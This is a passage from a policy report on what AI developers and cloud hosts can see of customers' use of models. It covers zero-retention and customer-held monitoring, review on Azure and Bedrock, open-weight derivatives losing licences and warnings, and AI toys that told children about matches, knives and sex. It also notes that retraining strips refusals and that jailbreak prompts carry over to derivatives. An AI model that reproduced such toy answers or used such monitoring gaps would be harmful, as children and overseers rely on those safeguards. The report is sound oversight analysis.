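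OpenAI responded on 19 August with a preview of Private Safety Processing (PSP), which Axios contrasted with Anthropic's rule in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI agreed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, and proposed to look for them without letting its staff read customers' text.

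Under PSP, a ZDR customer stores the text on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated system looks for patterns across related requests. If the system finds one, the customer receives a full alert and can investigate using its own records. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the problem, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. A customer that disagrees can share the conversations with OpenAI as part of an appeal.

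About two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) alongside Fable 5.1. Customers can keep the text in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. They send flags directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do.

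Both systems leave detection to the developer and most of the human review to the customer. OpenAI has explained more clearly than Anthropic what the developer learns. Anthropic says in its announcement that no review by its employees is "required", but it does not specify whether it receives a copy of each flag or a summary. Fully automated review is also off unless the customer switches it on, so a customer could store its own data and still have Anthropic's staff review flags.

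Customers have good reasons to want this arrangement. A bank's security team knows which employees should be testing its network, and the team may be the only group legally allowed to read the conversation. If someone has stolen the bank's credentials, the bank wants to know as soon as possible.

The arrangement works less well if the customer is part of the problem. A toymaker may have nobody to read a flag about its bear, or may prefer not to recall a popular toy. The developer, knowing only the category and severity, could close the account but might know too little to warn a family. The uses Anthropic names for EFS also don't include children's safety. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) called PSP a "competitive wedge" against Anthropic. Both companies are competing for business customers, but third parties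 did not choose either system and cannot switch to another.

Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of system. In a talk about such systems, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argued that technical barriers give stronger guarantees than a policy alone, and that outsiders can audit those guarantees. Tetali also listed unsolved problems, including how to handle appeals, incidents and software updates. These problems follow from the design, because a developer that cannot read a conversation must rely on the customer to show why an alert was wrong or what happened in an attack.

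OpenAI had promised to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. It now lists PSP among its API data controls and refers customers to an appendix of the white paper, so the paper has appeared. PSP has two versions. "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" requires customers to set up their own storage. "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing" applies when OpenAI tells a ZDR customer that a particular model is no longer eligible for ZDR. OpenAI then stores encrypted text on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. A customer that remembers only the August headline about preserving ZDR could miss that OpenAI retains text under the second version.

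EFS has been slower to roll out. Anthropic said it would introduce the system in phases from the autumn, and meanwhile offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable models for their internal business applications. After releasing Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Anthropic was still describing EFS as a phased introduction. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says eligible customers on Amazon's cloud have ZDR until 31 December 2026, and describes customer-held storage and keys as planned features.

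For these customers, Anthropic is therefore temporarily doing without the stored record that it said was necessary for effective detection. Limiting the exception to internal applications reduces the risk, because a bank's employees are easier to identify than the users of a public chatbot. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement also continue. But a general statement that Anthropic monitors Fable traffic across 30 days would be wrong for some of its largest customers.

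### Models that cloud hosts run

When a cloud host runs the model, the host may do all the reviewing. Microsoft does this for the models it calls "Azure Direct Models", which include OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Microsoft says that prompts and replies are not available to OpenAI, and that these models do not interact with any service OpenAI operates.

Microsoft's software looks for signs of repeated abuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and replies for review. Another automated system, which may be a language model, usually reviews the sample first. Microsoft employees read it if necessary. They need a manager's approval for access, use secured computers, and look up individual requests by number. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the employees who review samples work there.

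Some customers can opt out through what Microsoft calls modified abuse monitoring. Microsoft then doesn't store text for human review or have employees read it, but its software may still scan requests as they arrive. If Microsoft detects severe or recurring abuse, it can restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft offers the opt-out only to customers who have a Microsoft account team or are in an eligible programme, and may apply stricter conditions to some advanced models. An approved customer can confirm the change by checking that the "ContentLogging" setting is "false". A toymaker could show this setting to an auditor, though it would prove only that storage was off.

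Microsoft does not necessarily run the model behind a Microsoft product. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that since July, some requests to Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, have been able to run on OpenAI's infrastructure. The firm adds that users might not be able to tell the models OpenAI hosts from the ones Microsoft hosts. An employee who has read Microsoft's assurances about Azure could therefore wrongly apply them to Copilot.

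Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hosts models on a service called Bedrock, where the terms vary by model. For OpenAI's models, other than a few open-weight ones, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days, and checks it with automated tools. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for the same period, and its staff may read what the classifier flags. It stores nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, even if the customer's settings would allow storage, according to AWS's *Data retention*. A toymaker that switched from Fable to Opus to save money would therefore lose the 30-day record, perhaps without realising it.

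If AWS suspects a violation on any of these models, it may email the customer to ask how they use Bedrock. It can suspend customers who break the rules or don't answer. A toymaker could miss an email about a dangerous toy bear, and AWS does not say that it would also alert the model's developer.

Google's cloud also offers Claude Fable. Anthropic applies its Covered Models policy there, with at least 30 days' retention and automated review, and plans to support EFS. But Anthropic does not specify whether its own staff or Google's would read a flagged conversation. Google's arrangement can't be inferred from Amazon's, because each host can agree different terms with the same developer.

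The table summarises the terms for ordinary text. Most of the companies make an exception for images of child sexual abuse, which they may keep and review even under ZDR.

| Route | What the company keeps, and for how long | What scans it | Who may read it | Who receives a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, default | Prompts and replies, usually up to 30 days | OpenAI's software | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI |
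| OpenAI's API, ZDR | No text in abuse logs | OpenAI's software, request by request | Nobody at OpenAI | OpenAI, as a limited signal |
| OpenAI's API, ZDR with PSP | Text in the customer's own storage | OpenAI's software, across requests | The customer | The customer in full, OpenAI by category and severity |
| Anthropic's API, default | At least 30 days for Covered Models, otherwise according to the customer's terms | Anthropic's software | Anthropic's staff, for flagged content | Anthropic |
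| Anthropic's API, ZDR | Classifier results, and text only where law or misuse requires | Anthropic's software | Nobody, unless Anthropic keeps text under an exception | Anthropic |
| Claude with EFS | Recent text, in the customer's own cloud account if it chooses | Anthropic's software, across requests | The customer | The customer, with Anthropic's share unspecified |
| OpenAI's models on Azure, default | A sample selected for human review, with no period specified | Microsoft's software | Authorised Microsoft employees | Microsoft |
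| OpenAI's models on Azure, approved opt-out | No text for abuse review | Microsoft's software, as requests arrive | Nobody | Microsoft |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | All text, up to 30 days | Amazon's software | Amazon's staff | Amazon |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Flagged text, up to 30 days | Amazon's software | No human review specified | Amazon |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nothing | Possibly Amazon's software, as requests arrive | Nobody | Amazon |
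| Claude Fable on Google's cloud | At least 30 days | Automated systems | Not specified | Not specified |

OpenAI's announcements about its newest models are hard to match to rows in this table. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it added software that watches for the model taking unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that this software covers "all tool-using inference" in the company's external deployment, meaning work in which the model uses tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a task in the API stops if the software flags it. This monitoring would not apply to a bear that only talks, because it uses no tools. OpenAI doesn't specify whether "our external deployment" includes models that Microsoft or Amazon run.

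### Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock

Suppose the toymaker builds a luxury bear on Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock. When the model launched on 9 June, Bedrock required customers to use a setting called "provider_data_share" for it. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that this setting sent prompts and replies to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. Amazon warned in its launch post that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

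Many companies had chosen Bedrock because model developers never received their text. InfoQ quoted Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, who argued that the new rule removed the service's main advantage. On 12 June, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw the model from all users to comply with a US export-control directive. The model later returned to Bedrock.

By November, AWS had stopped sharing customers' text with model developers. A new setting, "aws_review", lets Amazon store the text on its own systems for up to 30 days and have its own staff review it, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to the model. The old setting still works, so the toymaker could have changed nothing since June while the reviewers changed from Anthropic's staff to Amazon's.

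Anyone who relied on InfoQ's June report would believe that Anthropic could read the bear's conversations. If a child had been harmed, the family's lawyers might ask Anthropic for records that Amazon held, and might accuse Anthropic of ignoring flags it had never received.

Amazon's own documentation can mislead in the opposite direction. If the toymaker still uses the old "provider_data_share" setting, AWS keeps the bear's conversations and its staff may read them, because AWS handles text under that setting in the same way as under the new one. AWS explains this below a table that shows who reviews content under each setting. In the table, the entry for "provider_data_share" begins with "No one" and then adds that review by the provider "is not supported today". A toymaker who stopped at "No one" could conclude that its conversations go unread.

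A reader who looked only at Anthropic's Covered Models page would make a different mistake and assume that Anthropic stores and checks the bear's conversations. Anthropic applies its retention rule on "every platform", including Bedrock, and calls the data "Anthropic-held" when explaining why some customers object. It doesn't mention there that Amazon does the reviewing on Bedrock. Anthropic also promises to keep text for at least 30 days and Amazon promises to keep it for at most 30, so both promises can hold only if Amazon keeps everything for exactly 30 days.

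Two Amazon documents differ on which conversations its staff may read. AWS writes in *Data retention* that it may review content "on any request", but in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* it limits any human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged. The narrower version is probably closer to ordinary practice, since nobody could read everything, but the customer has agreed to the broader one.

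As of November 2026, Amazon stores all conversations with Fable 5 on Bedrock for up to 30 days, scans them and may have its staff read those that its software flags. Anthropic requires this review but does not receive the conversations. Some approved customers are exempt until the end of the year. Neither Anthropic nor Amazon has put these three sentences' worth of facts in one place, so a reader has to piece them together from all these documents. If Anthropic announced that it requires human review of Fable 5 traffic, the statement would be true, but most parents would think that Anthropic's staff do the reviewing.

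The division of work may also matter in court. If Amazon's reviewers ignored months of flags about the bear, that would be evidence of carelessness by Amazon. Anthropic might still have to explain how it checked that Amazon was doing the reviews Anthropic had required.

### Government and classified systems

Developers say less about what they can see when governments use their models, and outsiders have almost no way to check it. OpenAI gave the most detailed account at the end of February 2026, when it described its agreement to supply models for classified work at the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. It said it would provide the models only through the cloud and run its own safety software, and that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would take part. OpenAI argued that these arrangements would let it independently verify that the department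 respected the agreed limits on use.

That account describes the planned system. OpenAI did not say how many conversations its cleared staff would read or what they would do about a violation. A person harmed by a classified operation would also be unlikely to learn that a model was involved.

Anthropic claimed much less access in a court case against the same department in March 2026. Officials had suggested that the company might interfere with its models during military operations. Anthropic answered that it could not switch off or alter a model the military was using, and could not see military users' prompts. Stressing its lack of access helped Anthropic's defence. But if the statement is accurate, Anthropic depended on the department and its contractors to report violations of its usage policy in those systems.

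Ordinary commercial arrangements may not apply to government customers either. Directions on Microsoft reported that the OpenAI-operated models in Microsoft 365 Copilot are not available in Microsoft's government clouds. A government official and a company employee could therefore both use Copilot while different companies handle their requests.

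## What developers can say about open-weight models and their derivatives

A government department has a contract with the company whose model it uses, but a toymaker that downloads an open-weight model may never contact the developer. The developer does not monitor the downloaded model and can say so in one sentence. But readers who have heard it promise to monitor "our models" may never see that sentence.

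### What a download leaves behind

A model's weights are a file of numbers. OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, takes up less than 14 gigabytes and can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Suppose a toymaker copies that file to its own server, and its toy bear sends a child's question there. The server calculates a reply and sends it back to the bear. OpenAI takes no part in this and learns of a dangerous reply only if somebody reports it.

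A developer also can't recall weights. If Wexcombe finds a flaw in a model that people have downloaded, it can publish a corrected version and delete the old one from its site, but existing copies will keep working.

A developer also can't rely on the safeguards it built in. It adjusts a model's weights to make the model refuse some requests, but anyone who continues training the model changes the weights again, and may remove the refusals on purpose or weaken them by accident. The filters that a developer runs on its own servers don't come with the download. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that determined attackers could retrain the models and that it could not then add protections or revoke access. It also warns that some companies will need extra safeguards to match those on its API.

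### Licences, model cards and usage policies

A developer usually releases weights with a copyright licence and a model card, a document describing what the model can do and how the developer tested it. Meta and Google used to write their own licences, with rules on use, but both have switched to Apache 2.0, a standard software licence without such rules, for their newest open models. Google made the switch with Gemma 4 (Google, *Gemma 4*, 2026), and Meta with Muse Glimmer, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Earlier Llama and Gemma models still circulate under the restrictive terms.

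| Release | Rules on use | Statement that the developer doesn't monitor | Who should add safeguards | What a derivative inherits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | A long list of prohibited uses | None | Whoever builds the system | The licence, the prohibited uses and the name "Llama" |
| Gemma, before version 4 | A separate list of prohibited uses | None | Developers of applications | The prohibited uses, as an enforceable term |
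| gpt-oss | Compliance with the law | On a help page, under privacy | Companies that deploy it, in some contexts | Apache 2.0 notices |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None in the licence | None in the licence | Nobody named in the licence | The MIT licence notice |
| Qwen3 | None in the licence | None in the licence | Nobody named in the licence | Apache 2.0 notices |

Meta's and Google's older terms look the most protective. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* incorporates a list of prohibited uses and requires anyone who passes on a Gemma model or a derivative to give the recipient a copy of the agreement. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" when it believes someone has broken the terms. It could do that on its own servers, but it cannot switch off a copy in a toymaker's office. A toymaker's lawyer could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude from the clause that Google had kept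 some control.

OpenAI's usage policy for gpt-oss-20b is two sentences long and requires only that users comply with applicable law. It does not include the ban on exposing minors to age-inappropriate content that applies to a toymaker using OpenAI's API.

OpenAI comes closest to telling people that nobody monitors self-hosted models. Its help page for the gpt-oss models states that OpenAI does not receive or process data sent to self-hosted models, unless the customer shares the data or uses one of its "managed hosting partners". This appears under "Privacy and data", to reassure companies with confidential information. The page doesn't add that OpenAI therefore won't notice a dangerous bear. OpenAI also doesn't specify what data it receives from the hosting partners.

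On the same page, OpenAI invites people to report gpt-oss content that violates its policies. A parent could use the form, but explaining to a child how to light a match may be legal, in which case the bear's explanation did not violate the two-sentence policy. Even if it did, OpenAI can't cut off the toymaker's access to a model on the toymaker's own server. OpenAI could contact the company if the parent could identify it.

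OpenAI offers integrators its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which judge whether a piece of text breaks a policy the integrator has written. A toymaker could write the rule "never explain how to start a fire" and have the model check every reply before the toy says it. The toymaker would have to set this up itself, because OpenAI gives no hands-on help with self-hosted models.

The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 in 2025 under the permissive MIT and Apache licences, respectively. According to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起*, over 80% of the Chinese models on Hugging Face with more than 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licences. The MIT and Apache licences both disclaim warranties and limit liability, so an integrator probably can't sue the developer, but they don't state whether anyone reviews how people use the model.

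The rules can also depend on how a developer accesses a model, even when the weights are the same. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, Dawid_M asked on Google's developer forum what the terms allowed when using Gemma 4 through Google's API. Someone replied on Google's behalf that Google's API terms and Prohibited Use Policy applied because Dawid_M had not downloaded the weights. Two toymakers could therefore sell identical bears running Gemma 4, but Google's list of prohibited uses would bind only the one using the API.

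### Why developers rarely enforce the rules

Klyman describes practical and legal barriers to enforcing rules on open-weight models. The practical barrier is that developers have few ways to observe a model that runs on somebody else's computer, so they would usually have to learn of a breach from a customer, a journalist or the offender.

Even a developer that learned of a licence breach might have a weak case. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights, which a computer produces by calculation. If it doesn't, someone who ignores a copyright licence may not have infringed anything. Klyman also cites an argument that people who receive a model under such a licence need not enforce its rules against those they pass it to, and that the original developer can't sue those later recipients. Gemma's older terms are meant to address the first part of that argument by requiring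 each distributor to bind the next one, but Google would still have to find the distributor that failed to do so.

Klyman still sees some value in the rules. Most companies will probably comply to avoid legal risk, and most individuals have no wish to generate prohibited content. A toymaker's lawyers might veto a product because of a clause that Meta would never enforce. A ban can therefore reduce misuse by cautious companies but have little effect on a determined offender.

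The best-known breach was of Meta's ban on military use of its Llama models. In November 2024, Reuters reported that six researchers from three Chinese institutions had built a military question-answering tool, ChatBIT, on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had described their work in a paper that June but did not say whether anyone had put the tool into service.

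A Meta executive told Reuters that any use of Meta's models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and contrary to company policy. The company argued that one outdated American model made little difference to a country investing heavily in AI. Meta could not cut off access by closing an account, and it announced no legal action. Three days after the report, it said it would make Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors, which required an exception to its ban on military use. It later extended the offer to American allies.

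ChatBIT became known because its makers published a paper about it. If a military had kept such work secret, Meta would not have known to object, so the absence of other reported cases is weak evidence that people follow the rules.

### How many models "our models" might include

Hugging Face is the main website where developers publish open-weight models. It hosts over 3 million, including more than 170,000 derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

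Counts of derivatives vary by source. Hugging Face counted 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models in August, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) the same month that Qwen had more than 300,000. In its launch post for Gemma 4, Google reported over 100,000 variants of Gemma alone. The companies may have included models on other sites or used a looser definition, and both have a commercial reason to prefer larger numbers.

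Definitions of a derived model differ. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) treats a model as derived only if it starts from another model's weights. Google's older Gemma terms also cover a model trained to imitate Gemma using Gemma's output, even if it contains none of Gemma's weights. No public count includes a version that a toymaker has retrained and kept on its own server.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models and traced 146 derivatives of one model in IBM's Granite series. Eighteen derived directly from IBM's original. Five of these were fine-tuned (trained further), and the rest were quantised (stored with less precise numbers so that they would run on smaller computers). Two of the fine-tuned models had descendants, and the family reached five generations. If IBM promised to monitor "our Granite models",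 a reader could take that to include or exclude the 146 derivatives.

### Rules and warnings that disappear

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences in 320,065 pairs of parent models and direct descendants. The licence had changed in 15% of the pairs, usually to a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence most often changed to Apache or MIT, although Google's terms required anyone distributing a derivative to pass the restrictions on. A toymaker that downloaded such a derivative would see a licence with no restrictions on use and could break Google's terms without knowing it.

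RedMonk, an analyst firm, scanned about 2.9 million models for *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) and found that almost 70% had no licence. It also warns that some models carry an Apache label even though their makers used Llama, whose licence doesn't allow that.

Most of the remaining restrictions are lost when a model becomes part of an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, the application's permissive licence dropped the model's restrictions. Licences written for AI models, which often limit use, were kept in only 0.4% of cases.

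These figures probably overstate how often programmers break the rules, because a programmer can put a permissive licence on their own code while the model it loads keeps its own terms. Jewitt and colleagues counter that many AI licences require the application to include the original terms. Either way, the figures show that someone who reads only the application's licence will rarely learn of the model's rules.

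Even permissive licences usually require people to keep the original copyright notice, which would at least identify the developer. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), a later study by the same group, found that 95.8% of models with a permissive label lacked the full licence text. Among applications using models that had both the licence text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. Original developers can also leave out the licence text. In *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File*, namton1727 pointed out to Google that one of its Gemma 4 repositories had an Apache label but no licence file.

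Safety warnings are at least as fragile, because they usually appear in the model card. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its descendant's, and that about 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), an earlier analysis of over 800,000 models, found that about 60% had no card or one with no useful information about the model's origins. It estimated that fewer than half of the other cards named the immediate parent.

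Meta's model card for Llama advises developers who build on the model to add their own guardrails. A toymaker that uses a third-generation derivative with a two-line model card may never read that advice, and may not know that the model comes from Llama. It could then assume that an earlier developer had dealt with safety.

A base model's flaws carry over to its derivatives more reliably than its documentation does. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that prompts designed to defeat a base model's safeguards work better on its derivatives than prompts designed on unrelated models do. The paper proposes a way to reconstruct how models are related without relying on their model cards. Training makes a model assign higher probability to the text it trained on, so comparing these probabilities across models can suggest which was derived from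 which. An integrator could use such a test to check whether a contractor started from the model it named.

A developer has fewer derivatives to check if it looks only at the ones people use. On Hugging Face, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads ever, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Wexcombe could plausibly test its 50 most downloaded derivatives each quarter and publish the results. It would then know whether those models still refused dangerous requests from children, though it couldn't see any child's conversation.

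### The gap on Amazon's cloud

A company that doesn't want to run gpt-oss itself can rent it on Amazon Bedrock. The conversations then pass through Amazon's servers, so Amazon could check them. Amazon keeps flagged traffic from OpenAI's closed models for later automated checks, but it exempts the two gpt-oss models and the two gpt-oss-safeguard models.

AWS gives no reason for exempting gpt-oss from the checks. OpenAI might require them as a condition of hosting its closed models, whereas Apache 2.0 lets anyone host gpt-oss without agreeing to any checks. AWS also reserves a general right to use automated abuse detection on Bedrock, so it may still scan gpt-oss traffic despite the exemption.

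Still, if a toymaker switched its bear from a closed OpenAI model to gpt-oss, Amazon would no longer store flagged conversations under that rule, much as switching from Claude Fable to Opus ends the 30-day record. The toymaker could truthfully say "Our bear uses OpenAI models on Amazon's cloud" both before and after the change.

### Does the developer's duty end at release?

The Partnership on AI, an American nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, published influential deployment guidance in 2023, before most of today's models existed. It recommended that developers of the most advanced models begin with staged releases and restricted access, and consider open release once they were confident they could manage the risks. In 2024, after a workshop with GitHub, it described what others in the AI supply chain could do to reduce risks, including those who adapt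 models, host them or build applications.

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time. It proposed that officials collect evidence about the risks, evaluate it and act if necessary. The NTIA called this monitoring, which meant tracking what open models can do and how they affect society, not reading people's conversations with individual products.

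American policy then moved further towards openness. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the NTIA's report, and that July the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open models. In the summer of 2026, Washington "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Companies have taken on some of the work of deciding what is safe to release. Meta has announced an independent board structure for decisions on model releases (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026).

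The argument for ending a developer's duty at release is that the developer no longer controls the model. Wexcombe can't see the bear's conversations, correct the toymaker's copy or stop anyone from retraining it. If the law held Wexcombe responsible for every derivative, it would be answering for strangers' decisions and might release nothing. That would hurt researchers, small companies and people who want to keep their data at home. The EU's test for modifiers reflects part of this reasoning by making some of them providers in their own right.

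But a developer that knows it will lose control of a model has a reason to take more care before release. OpenAI accepted this when it tested gpt-oss by training versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Its internal safety group concluded that these versions stayed below the company's "High" threshold. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reported that Meta declined to release the weights of Muse Spark earlier in 2026, citing safety, and later promised to open a version of the model. Meta had launched that version, Muse Spark 1.2, as a closed model only five days before the promise, so few misuses would have come to light.

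OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. On most of its biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the version of gpt-oss that had been deliberately made dangerous. This is a fair argument for a single release, since withholding a model prevents little harm if an equivalent is already available. It is weaker as a general policy, because if every developer compares its model with the last one somebody else released, each increase in risk can look small while the total grows. The comparison also covered only biology, so it doesn't help a developer decide whether a model is suitable for use in a toy.

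Treating release as the main point of care is the stronger view, because the developer can still choose then whether to share the weights. Under this view, developers would test altered versions of the model, write a model card that integrators can act on, and withhold the weights if the tests go badly. They would not be responsible for monitoring that no developer could carry out.

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a company that distributes a product may still have to warn people about a danger it discovers later, if the danger is serious enough and the company can identify and effectively reach the people at risk. Courts haven't settled whether weights count as a product, and Wexcombe may have no list of the people who downloaded its model. But it could post a warning on the model's page within hours of finding a flaw, and a toymaker that had downloaded the model there could check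 the page. A toymaker using a derivative whose card never mentions Wexcombe wouldn't know that the warning applied to its bear.

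## Cases in which stated or implied oversight fell short

Developers' monitoring has failed, or allegedly failed, in several cases since 2025. The useful questions about each are what the company had said, what it could see, what it did, and whether anyone is known to have relied on what it said. Many of the facts come from lawyers and campaigners, so readers need to separate their allegations from what the companies have admitted.

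### FoloToy's bear

*Trouble in Toyland 2025*, PIRG's annual report on toy safety (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), described tests of AI toys sold in the United States. The researchers bought four toys but could fully test only three, because the fourth wouldn't stay connected to the internet. They asked each toy about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and raised subjects such as sex. They also checked each toy's privacy features and parental controls, and whether it tried to keep a child playing.

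A stuffed rocket from Curio refused most of the questions about dangerous objects. Kumma, FoloToy's bear, told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. It explained in the manner of a kindly adult how to strike a match, and compared blowing it out to blowing out "a birthday candle". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026) reprints that answer. Kumma also discussed sexual fetishes and brought up some the researchers hadn't mentioned. The toys didn't always answer the same question in the same way, so the published answers are only a sample of what a child might hear.

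Before any of this became public, PIRG asked OpenAI about companies that build children's products on its models. OpenAI pointed to its rules on protecting minors and said that it gives companies tools to detect harmful content and monitors its services for violations. Kumma was on sale at the time and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model. Murray and colleagues couldn't establish whether toymakers had to use the detection tools, or whether any did.

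A week after PIRG published its findings, OpenAI told NPR that it monitors and enforces its rules "to ensure our services are not used to harm minors" (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, 2025). This claim was bolder because, by saying "to ensure", OpenAI promised a result. OpenAI also confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy, which it did only after PIRG's tests.

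OpenAI could probably have read many of the bear's conversations. Its default terms let it keep API text for up to 30 days, though FoloToy might have arranged something different. OpenAI would not have received text from bears whose owners had switched to another company's model. It has not said publicly whether its software flagged anything from FoloToy before PIRG's report. The software may have missed the conversations, or staff may have ignored its flags. It is also possible that few real children had led the bear onto such subjects, in which case monitoring would hardly have failed.

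OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access indefinitely, according to ArcaMax. Futurism reported that FoloToy stopped selling all its toys while it carried out a safety audit. The toys were back on sale before the end of the month, and Futurism found that FoloToy's website was offering Kumma's owners two versions of GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model.

FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 in March 2026, Landymore wrote in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, although OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. PIRG noted that FoloToy's claim might be false. Landymore suggested that FoloToy might have opened an account under another name or switched to one of OpenAI's open-weight models, but GPT-5.1 isn't one of those. FoloToy might also have used a cloud host. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure without passing the prompts to OpenAI, so FoloToy could have lost its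 OpenAI account and still had GPT-5.1 in the bear. Nobody has produced evidence that it did, but OpenAI's answer about the account doesn't establish which model the bear uses, which is what a parent would want to know.

Nobody has shown that a parent or FoloToy relied on OpenAI's monitoring. The testers were adults, and PIRG did not report that a child had been hurt. Parents could have relied on OpenAI only if they knew its model was in the toy. FoloToy named the model, but Curio mentioned OpenAI only in a fine-print list of companies that might receive a child's information. The packaging of a third toy, a robot called Miko 3, did not name a model.

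### PIRG's sign-up test

PIRG next investigated how models intended for adults get into toys, and published *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys* on 2 March 2026. R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich wrote the report, according to a PIRG email reprinted in Giese's *AI chatbots aren't for kids...so why are they in toys?* (2026). The testers applied to five developers for the kind of access a toymaker would need. They signed up as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, so anyone who read the account name could have guessed its purpose.

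| Developer | Did it ask what the customer would build? | A relevant rule on age |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Users of its own chatbot must be at least 13 |
| Google | No | Customers may not use its models in products for minors |
| Meta | No | Users of its own chatbot must be at least 13 |
| xAI | No | Users of its own chatbot must be at least 13 |
| Anthropic | Yes, and whether the product was for minors | Users of its own chatbot must be at least 18 |

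Google had the strictest rule for customers, a ban on products for minors, but it didn't ask a company with "AI Toy" in its name whether it was making an AI toy. PIRG also found at least five toys advertised online as using Google's Gemini models. Some of those claims may be false, but Google could have investigated them by reading the same advertisements.

Anthropic's question to customers about their plans is a modest safeguard, because a toymaker could lie. But the answers would give Anthropic a list of accounts to check first, and a toymaker that lied would find it harder to claim later that it had misunderstood the rules. Cross told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who says they are making a product for children.

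Developers have a reasonable case for not questioning every customer at sign-up. A company with millions of customers can't investigate each one before they start work, and a customer's plans may change later. Checking what customers do after sign-up could protect children better than a form. That argument depends on the later checks working for toys. PIRG's test is good evidence about how developers vet customers, but it provides almost no evidence about whether later checks work, because the teddy bears PIRG built on three of the platforms were simulations that no children used.

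OpenAI's reply to PIRG in March was more cautious than its November statement. OpenAI wrote that it acts against developers "when we determine that they have violated our policies" and runs classifiers "to help ensure" that its services do not harm minors. In November it had claimed to monitor and enforce "to ensure" this. The March wording is an improvement because OpenAI named a method and no longer promised a result, though nobody outside the company knows whether it meant to retreat from the earlier claim. A toymaker still couldn't learn from the reply whether the classifiers would detect a toy bear explaining how to light a match.

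OpenAI's positions on age were also hard to reconcile. It told PIRG in 2025 that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, yet it let several toymakers use them in products for young children. Enforcing the age rule literally would have meant closing those toymakers' accounts. OpenAI evidently treated the toymaker as the user and the child as the toymaker's responsibility, which few parents would guess.

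### Alilo's bunny

In December 2025, PIRG reported that another toy, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, had discussed sexual subjects. Alilo intended the bunny for children aged three and up and claimed that it ran on the smaller version of GPT-4o, according to Futurism. OpenAI responded that it had seen no activity from Alilo's domain on its API.

Nobody has shown that this was untrue, but it is weak evidence about whether the bunny used OpenAI's models. An API request identifies the customer by a secret key linked to an account, and doesn't have to name the toy or its maker. If a contractor had built the bunny's software, the requests would have come from the contractor's servers with the contractor's key. A search for Alilo's domain would have found nothing, even if an OpenAI model had generated everything the bunny said.

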